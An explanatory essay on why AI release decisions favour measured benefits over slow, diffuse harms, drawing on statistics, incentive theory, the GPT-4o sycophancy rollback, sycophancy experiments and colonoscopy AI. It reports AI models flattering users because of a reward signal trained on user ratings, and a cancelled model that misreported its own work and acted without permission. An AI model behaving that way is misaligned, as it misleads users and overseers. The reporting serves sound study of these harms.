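# Why decisions to release AI systems favour measured benefits over slow, widely spread harms

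## What can be measured before a release, and what cannot

A deployment decision is a choice to release an AI system to users or to adopt one in an institution such as a hospital, or a later choice to keep, change or withdraw it. Some of the evidence relevant to these decisions takes much longer to gather than the rest. A company can score a new model on a set of test problems overnight, but finding out whether two years with the model leave people lonelier or worse at their jobs takes at least two years. Some researchers therefore suspect that deployment decisions lean towards release, because the benefits have been measured by the time of the decision and the slower harms have not. This suspicion can be tested, and in any given case it could be wrong because the feared harm never existed or because real benefits also went unmeasured.

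### Launch day

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model for professional work, and a cheaper one, GPT-6.2 Sol. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, leads with better results for less money. Riley (2026) gives the figures in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for multistep professional work, Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor at under a third of the cost. It beat Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. Its pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than double Fable's. Basis, an accounting start-up with early access, said its long accounting jobs took half as long on average, and the most complex ones took up to 73% less time.

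These are legible benefits, meaning gains that existing instruments can quickly quantify and attribute to the system. The benchmark scores are also proxy measures, which are easy to obtain and stand in for something people care about more. Agents' Last Exam is a proxy for work at real firms, much as a cholesterol reading is a proxy for heart attacks, which doctors call a surrogate endpoint.

Companies also have revenue figures and A/B test results, which seldom appear in launch announcements. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users for a short time while others keep the old one, and records both groups' ratings, clicks and return visits. OpenAI released a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model partly because of good A/B results, then withdrew it within days.

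Developers also measure some harms before a release. This autumn, less than two months before the November release, OpenAI called off the launch of its flagship GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in internal tests of staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from catastrophic risk to the model's welfare.

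Tests before a release mostly look for things a model does during the test, such as giving a dangerous answer or breaking out of a sandbox. Even the tests closest to users' lives examine the model's side of the conversation. Anthropic checked how its model handles talk of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists mental-health benchmarks that use simulated users. No heading in Anthropic's table of contents names a study that followed people through months of use. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

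A harm is diffuse if it is small for each person affected but spread over many people, so that no single case stands out. It is delayed if it appears only after a long period of use, usually after the release decision. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, sort the long-run risks of chatbots into cognitive, social and emotional, epistemic (to do with belief and knowledge) and clinical ones, and some of these could be both diffuse and delayed. A programmer who lets an assistant find every bug for a year may get worse at finding bugs alone. This would be deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with assistance. Someone who talks to a chatbot about their worries every evening may call friends a little less often. A user may grow surer of a mistaken belief because of the assistant's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with,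 flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. All three are only possibilities so far, and it is hard to find out whether they happen.

### Small effects need large samples

Researchers compare effects on different outcomes by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), which means dividing the difference between two groups by the normal spread of the outcome. On an intelligence test with an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm.

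For a comparison of two equal groups, Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a formula short enough to memorise:

n ≈ 16 s² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to detect. When the difference is expressed in standard deviations, as an effect size, n is 16 divided by the effect size squared.

The 16 comes from two requirements. The observed difference must exceed about two standard errors to count as significant, and it must do so four times in five. About 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the true difference, d, must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.84 standard errors in total. The standard error of a difference between two groups of size n is the square root of 2s²/n, where s is the standard deviation within each group. Solving for n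 gives about 16s²/d².

Lehr's formula estimates the number of people needed per group by dividing 16 by the square of the effect size in standard deviations (SD). Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, which is large by the standards of social science, takes 64 people per group. An effect of 0.1 SD takes 1,600 and one of 0.05 SD takes 6,400, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. For 90% power, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21, which raises the requirement for an effect of 0.05 SD to 8,400 per group.

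The designer of a study also has to guess the size of the effect beforehand, and the number of participants needed depends heavily on that guess. *Sample size calculations*, a medical article that applies Lehr's rule to blood pressure, takes its most and least optimistic assumptions from one systematic review. The study would need 75 patients per group under the most optimistic assumptions and 4,624 under the least. No comparable review exists of how a year of using a model released last week affects its users.

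An effect of 0.05 SD hardly matters for one person, but it can affect many people across a large population. Suppose that scores on a loneliness scale follow a bell curve and that clinicians worry about people who score more than 2 SD above the average, who make up about 2.3% of the population. If everyone's score rose by 0.05 SD, that share would become about 2.6%. Among 100 million users, roughly 280,000 more people would be above the threshold. A trial with 100 people per group would have about a 6% chance of detecting the shift, barely higher than its false-alarm rate.

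A large consumer company can easily put a million people into each arm of an A/B test, which by Lehr's formula is enough to detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations. It would still miss an effect on loneliness, because a normal A/B test records clicks and ratings, not how lonely people are. Academic trials tend to use the right questionnaire, but on a few hundred people, which is too few to detect an effect that small.

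Rare and severe events need a different calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three, which applies to complications they have never seen. If none of n patients has suffered the complication after an operation, and n is above 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This is approximately the risk p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no complications in n patients, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

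Under this rule, a pilot with 3,000 users and no psychiatric crises is compatible with any rate from zero to one in 1,000. At that upper limit, 100,000 people among 100 million users would have a crisis. To lower the limit to one in a million, a company would need three million users without a single case.

The arithmetic is the same for benefits and harms, so a 0.05 SD improvement in mood is as hard to detect as a 0.05 SD decline. The imbalance arises because the benefits on the launch page are large and concentrated, such as halving the time an accounting job takes, while many of the suspected harms are small.

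### Effects that take a year

An A/B test usually runs for days or weeks. If a harm takes a year to develop, a larger test of the same length helps very little. Suppose a skill declines at a steady rate and is 0.1 SD lower after twelve months. A study that measures people at the end of the year needs 1,600 people per group to detect the decline. After four weeks the decline is less than 0.008 SD, and detecting it takes about 270,000 people per group. If the decline starts only in the sixth month, a four-week test can't detect it at any sample size.

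Academic trials run slightly longer. The five controlled studies of chatbot users that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between three and twelve weeks. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. A twelve-week trial that started on launch day would still have been running when the successor came out. This matters less when a harm comes from behaviour that successive models share, such as agreeing too readily, because the findings should carry over to the next version. Findings about the quirks of one release may be out of date before they are published.

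### Sorting out the cause

Time saved is easy to attribute to a model because a developer can run the new model and an older one on the same tasks. OpenAI did this with computer tasks, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports roughly 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

People are harder to compare. Those who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day differed from light users before they opened it, and they may have started using it because they were lonely. Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor affects both exposure and outcome and so produces a misleading association. The outcome can also cause the exposure, or each can cause the other. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation,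 the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. The same user may also have changed jobs, moved house and started working from home, any of which could have contributed to the isolation.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the rate of harm per use. If reports double in a year while use triples, and reporting habits stay the same, the rate of harm per use has fallen even though the number of reports has risen.

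### Rewards for the task with a number

Even a company with no stake in the answer would face the difficulties described so far. Real companies also pay people for results, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed what tends to happen when only some of those results are measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills tested in the exam.

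In the model a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and bears a personal cost C that depends on both. The employer gains B from the two efforts together. Only the first task leaves a measurable trace, equal to t₁ plus random noise with variance σ₁². The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α₁ for each unit of measured output. The worker dislikes risk to a degree r, and noisy pay is risky pay. Provided that the worker does some of both tasks, the best rate for the employer to set is

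α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and it is positive when the two compete for the same hours.

The numerator is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the unmeasured one. A worker adds effort to a task until any more would not be worth the extra pay, so when α₁ rises, the worker puts more effort into the first task. If the tasks compete, this makes effort on the second task harder. Since the second task earns no bonus, the worker cuts it back by C₁₂/C₂₂ units for each extra unit of the first, and the employer loses B₂ on every unit cut. The denominator lowers the rate further to account for noise and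 the worker's dislike of risk.

Suppose, for example, that B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·σ₁² all equal 1. When the tasks do not compete, the best rate is 0.5. With C₁₂ at 0.5, it drops to about 0.29. If the unmeasured task is then worth twice as much to the employer, the best rate is zero, so the employer should pay a fixed wage and leave the good measure unused. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when a builder's unmeasured care is essential to the job, a fixed wage is best even if the builder does not mind risk.

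Like the teacher, a product team has two tasks. The first is to raise benchmark scores and revenue, and the second is to find out what the product does to people over two years. A company that ties bonuses and promotions to the first should expect less of the second, even if nobody there is cynical. Applying the model to AI companies is an analogy, since Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about teachers, builders and sales staff, and it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. It also depends on C₁₂ being positive, which seems likely when the same researchers and computing budget serve both tasks. The problem is smaller where users notice a harm and leave, because revenue then measures part of the second task, but this doesn't happen with slow harms that users never connect with the product.

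Holmstrom and Milgrom also find a remedy other than weaker bonuses. In their model, an employer does better to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For an AI developer, that would mean a separate group for long-term effects, with pay that does not depend on launches.

### The Trajectory Neglect argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, three computer scientists at Arizona State University, named a related idea "trajectory neglect". They define it as the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work prioritises vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They trace it to three sources. The first is salience, because reviewers can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, while a gradual shift in someone's confidence or reliance leaves no comparable record. The second is attribution,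 for the reasons already given. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring procedure, whereas researchers studying users must decide which outcome counts, over what period and against what baseline, and the average result may hide a subgroup that fares badly.

They conclude from this that a developer who samples a model's replies and finds none unacceptable has learned something about those replies, but not whether sustained use is safe. This is true even of tests with several turns of conversation if the evaluators grade only the final answer.

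Li and colleagues present no new data in this position paper, and they caution that low visibility makes a harm harder to find but is not evidence that the harm exists. Repeated use can help people learn or feel supported, and they cite studies in which AI companions briefly relieved loneliness. They ask anyone who alleges a harm to name the adverse outcome first and then examine its relation to AI use. They respond to the objection that long studies are expensive and would hold back useful systems by proposing to match the evidence required to the system's role, so that a tool for one isolated task needs much less evidence than a persistent personal adviser.

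Their comparison is between slow and catastrophic harms, so it does not by itself establish that developers give slow harms too little weight against benefits. Showing that would require cases in which developers released a system because of a benefit and a harm of known size turned up later. It would also require cases in which researchers looked properly for harm and found none.

### Designs for slower questions

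In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the product, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to it. Mitchell and colleagues list the weak points: volunteers drop out, may not resemble ordinary users, and may behave differently when they know someone is logging their chats. A trial can also go wrong through interference, when one person's use changes the outcomes of others, including people in the comparison group.

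Once nearly everyone has a product, it is hard to find first-time users for a trial. Researchers can instead run a deactivation experiment, in which they recruit existing users and pay a randomly chosen group to stop using the product for a time. This measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started.

Instead of random assignment, a natural experiment uses an accident of timing or place, such as a launch that reached some towns a year before others. It can cover whole populations and long periods, but its results are only as reliable as the assumption that the early and late towns would otherwise have developed alike.

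A cohort study follows the same people over time and compares those with more exposure to those with less. It can run for decades and does not require permission to launch or withhold anything. Researchers can adjust for the differences between people that they recorded, but confounding by unrecorded differences remains.

Post-market surveillance is the organised monitoring of a product's effects after it goes on sale, as regulators do with medicines. It can detect events too rare to show up in any trial because it covers all users. The nearest equivalent for AI is a handful of public incident databases that draw on news reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these databases over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse harms.

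## A ChatGPT update released on good test results

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the flagship model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's account of its own mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Outsiders cannot check the internal results behind it. Still, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who specialises in training chatbots on human feedback, predicted that people would cite it as one of the best summaries of how developers make such decisions.

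### The checks before launch

OpenAI checked each new version of a ChatGPT model in four ways. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced model designers talked to it, in what staff called "vibe checks", to catch faults that automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations examined its answers on subjects such as suicide and health, and whether it would help a malicious user. A small A/B test compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much they used the product.

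OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. These evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had seen people form emotional relationships with the talking version of GPT-4o and had warned of "emotional reliance" (AllSides, 2024). Some of its researchers were studying that problem, but the release process did not yet include their work.

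### How user ratings became a training signal

OpenAI turns a raw language model into a chatbot by first training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and each has a weight that sets how much it counts.

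The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. Let P be the score from the primary signal, U the score from user ratings and w the weight on user ratings. The total reward is then

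R = (1 − w)·P + w·U

Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.) The candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when w is 0.2, but loses by 0.68 to 0.72 when w is 0.4. The flattering reply wins whenever w is above one third, even though the candid reply scores higher on the primary signal. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem in teaching, where a bonus for test scores draws teachers' effort away from everything else.

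Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise, so ChatGPT learned to give replies that scored well without being better. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. This is the case when ChatGPT users give a reply a thumbs-up.

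The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic. It reported no experiment that removed them one at a time.

### Good scores against a bad feeling

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of A/B test users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

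Lambert finds the choice easy to understand because the company had, by his estimate, perhaps hundreds of signals to check, and researchers are used to trusting a measurement over a hunch. He rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) is more critical, noting that the launch followed a year of departures from OpenAI's safety teams and came two weeks after the *Financial Times* reported deep cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. Both explanations could be partly right. Under either one, OpenAI gave the measurements more weight than the doubt its testers had raised.

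If users like flattery, an A/B test records it as an improvement rather than a harm. Testing more users would only have made this wrong result look more certain. Thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train the model, so they could hardly serve as an independent check on the effects of that training.

### Four days in April

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

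People noticed the failure quickly because it was so conspicuous. Georgetown Law lists replies in which ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Another user reported that after an hour's conversation it insisted they were a divine messenger. Anyone can see what is wrong with such replies without comparing them to a control group. A model that took the user's side slightly too often in arguments with a spouse would have produced few screenshots worth sharing, and might have stayed in service much longer.

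The case is good evidence that favourable ratings can outweigh a concern that no one has quantified, but we can learn little from it about delayed harm. OpenAI's account does not measure how the update affected users, and after four days there may have been little to measure. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the rollback also took away a better assistant for most purposes, and no one has measured that loss.

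OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results were good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would let volunteers try some updates early. In July, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

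### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models from several developers, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer in all of these cases, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

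They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people were randomly assigned a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot and discussed a conflict from their own lives with it for eight turns.

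In the live conversations, sycophancy made people more convinced that they were right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for conviction and 1.04 to 1.34 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce the effects of sycophancy.

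Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live experiment they were also 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. A normal A/B test would have detected only these two results.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live experiment, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who felt surer of themselves may have had good reason to. The "dependence" in the title refers to a stated willingness to return after one conversation, which doesn't show that people formed a habit.

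Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed two of these problems by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and analysed data from 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters that the researchers chose because bad advice could do some damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o with different instructions, so the study did not test the April update itself.

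The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance, and the sycophantic chatbot differed from the neutral one on only one of them. People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot, and this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The study found no significant effect on how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility or their tendency to rate themselves above other people.

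The groups also differed on a secondary, exploratory measure, satisfaction with real-life social contact. It averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being.

These effects are small, close to the limit of what the study could detect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people, enough by Lehr's formula to detect a difference of roughly 0.22 SD. Repeated measurements and adjustment for starting scores make smaller differences detectable, but the study could easily have missed a true effect of 0.05 or 0.1 SD on the outcomes where it found no effect. It is also unknown whether the two effects it did find would grow, level off or fade over a year.

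In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This seems at odds with the large effects that Cheng and colleagues reported, although blaming someone is a different outcome from refusing to apologise. It still strengthens the suspicion that part of the earlier effect came from the critical replies.

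The two teams agree that users like sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot also found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. A company that ran the same trial and recorded only those ratings would have concluded that sycophancy was good for its users.

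### What can block a release now

OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a set of test conversations for each. A language model checks whether the replies break OpenAI's policies, for example by encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported emotional reliance as one of six categories in its tests for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI warns that the tests use unusually difficult cases and do not indicate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

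These tests would probably detect a chatbot telling a teenager that it was a better friend than the ones at school. But they assess only the model's replies, so they would miss the changes the three-week study found in how people felt about their social lives.

Later that September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in other ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

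The company therefore gave up a more capable model because of its behaviour, which it had failed to do in April 2025. The obvious difference is that this time the bad behaviour showed up in test results. OpenAI had introduced new alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra, including tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope. It had also made some alignment tests a condition of using such models, even internally.

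The two decisions fit the rule that a harm can block a release only once it has a test, but there are other possible explanations. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions is more alarming than a chatbot that flatters them, and Zeff notes that the cancellation followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. OpenAI might have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had only its testers' word and no test results.

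Testing for a harm is also not enough if a bad result can't block a release. OpenAI already had deception tests in April 2025, but a bad score did not normally stop a launch. The company later allowed such results to block a release, and by September 2026 deception was one of two reasons for cancelling a flagship model. The GPT-4o rollback shows that a harm can end a release without any test if it is glaring enough and users complain.

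Better evidence would be a launch that OpenAI cancelled because its testers were uneasy despite good scores, as it promised in May 2025 to do. GPT-6.1 Astra is not such a case, because its alignment scores were bad. OpenAI may have cancelled other launches for this reason without announcing it, since outsiders seldom hear about unreleased updates.

A test for slow effects on users would look much like the three-week study. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing all twelve conversations. Paying 1,000 people on those terms would cost about $154,000 even if each conversation took a full hour, and two groups of 500 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The three-week delay would be a bigger obstacle for a developer than the money, in a year when OpenAI replaced its flagship model after 75 days. The trial would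 also miss any harm that takes longer than three weeks to appear.

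## AI polyp detection in colonoscopy: more findings, uncertain benefit, disputed loss of skill

When OpenAI released its April 2025 update, its evidence about users came from one small A/B test. Doctors had far more evidence about AI software that helps them find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. By March 2025, researchers had tested such software in 44 randomised controlled trials with more than 30,000 patients. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), a *BMJ* guideline, drew on all 44 trials. Doctors generally found more polyps with the software, but the guideline's panel found no direct evidence on whether fewer patients got cancer.

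In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining. The most important polyps are adenomas, because some of them turn into cancer. This takes 5 to 10 years, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), so removing an adenoma early can prevent the cancer. Endoscopists miss 10% to 20% of adenomas, either because the adenoma never comes into view or because they fail to recognise it on the screen.

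A neural network analyses the video in real time and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, so the software can help only with adenomas that appear on the screen. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024), the system only flags suspicious areas for the endoscopist to review.

### Counting adenomas instead of cancers

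The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients care more about whether they get cancer after a colonoscopy that should have prevented it, but this happens only about once per 1,000 patients per year, according to Zhang and colleagues. An endoscopist who examined 500 people and followed them all for three years would expect one or two such cancers, too few to show how careful the endoscopist is. The detection rate is available as soon as a laboratory has examined the tissue, and each additional percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of later cancer.

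The detection rate is therefore a proxy measure, or surrogate endpoint. The software raised it by about 8 percentage points in the pooled trials. If each point cut the risk by 3%, patients would have 22% fewer cancers after colonoscopy (1 − 0.97⁸). But the 3% figure comes from comparing endoscopists with different detection rates. Those with high rates may also inspect the bowel more thoroughly and remove polyps more completely, and these habits, which the software does not teach, could prevent cancers regardless of how many adenomas a doctor finds.

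To validate a surrogate endpoint, researchers must show that it predicts the outcome, which they have done for adenoma detection. They must also show that when a treatment improves the surrogate, the outcome improves by a predictable amount. This requires trials that measure both. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that as of September 2026 no randomised trial had shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

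Finding an extra adenoma with AI may benefit patients less than finding an average one, because most of the extra ones are tiny. In one trial of 1,058 patients that Zhang and colleagues describe, endoscopists found 185 adenomas smaller than 5 mm with AI and 102 without it. They found 77 larger adenomas with AI and 58 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two trials in people whose stool tests had already shown blood. AI did not increase detection of advanced adenomas, the type most closely linked to cancer, in either trial. *AI helps colonoscopies detect more lesions in high-risk patients* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that a newer Taiwanese trial in high-risk patients did find more adenomas with AI, but adenoma detection is only a proxy for preventing cancer.

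AI has been tested better in breast screening, where a Swedish trial measured more than the number of cancers detected. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include those that screening missed, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was not statistically significant, so the trial showed that AI did not make interval cancers meaningfully more common, but not that it reduced them. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

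### What a simulation can and cannot add

Without such a trial for colonoscopy, the guideline panels relied on a microsimulation, a computer model that follows many simulated people one at a time. A typical model gives each person an age and sex, then randomly determines whether they develop an adenoma, whether it grows and whether it becomes cancer. At a simulated colonoscopy, the endoscopist has a set probability of finding an adenoma, removes it if found and schedules the next examination. The researchers run the model with the ordinary detection rate and again with the higher AI rate, then compare the number of cancers.

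Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans in their sixties for ten years. In a programme that screened people by colonoscopy, 824 developed bowel cancer when doctors worked without AI and 713 when they used it. That is 11 fewer per 10,000 people, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43 fewer to 21 more. The share of people who needed follow-up colonoscopies rose from 26.5% to 32.8%, because doctors call patients back sooner after finding adenomas. AI made much less difference in a second programme, which offered colonoscopy only after a positive stool test. There, the share who developed cancer fell from 5.82% to 5.77% and the share who needed follow-up rose from 52.3% to 53.1%.

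The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) used the same simulation. It estimated that there would be 11 fewer cancers, 2 fewer deaths and 635 more follow-up (surveillance) colonoscopies per 10,000 people, according to The Hospitalist (2025), a medical news publication. That is about 58 more colonoscopies for each cancer prevented and more than 300 for each death prevented. If detection rises by 8 percentage points, 800 more people per 10,000 learn that they have an adenoma, and 11 of them, or one in 73, avoid a cancer. This implies that few of the additional adenomas would have become dangerous within ten years.

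The simulation cannot validate the detection rate as a surrogate, because the value of finding more adenomas is one of its assumptions. Hassan and colleagues report that their results depended heavily on the assumed effects of screening on cancer risk and of AI on detection. According to an article in The Hospitalist, Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA panel, told GI & Hepatology News that the model "included a lot of assumptions", which lowered the panel's confidence.

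A trial could replace these assumptions with data, but it would need about 100,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to detect a fall from 0.82% to 0.71% with 80% power. The two groups together would be roughly six times the size of all 44 detection trials combined. This estimate uses Lehr's formula, in which the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who have it.

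### Three panels and three recommendations

The AGA chose not to recommend for or against the software. Its *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* says that AI improves detection but rates the evidence on cancers and deaths as very low in certainty. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique, a co-author of the guideline, says that the panel's draft favoured AI and that the panel changed it after heavy public comment.

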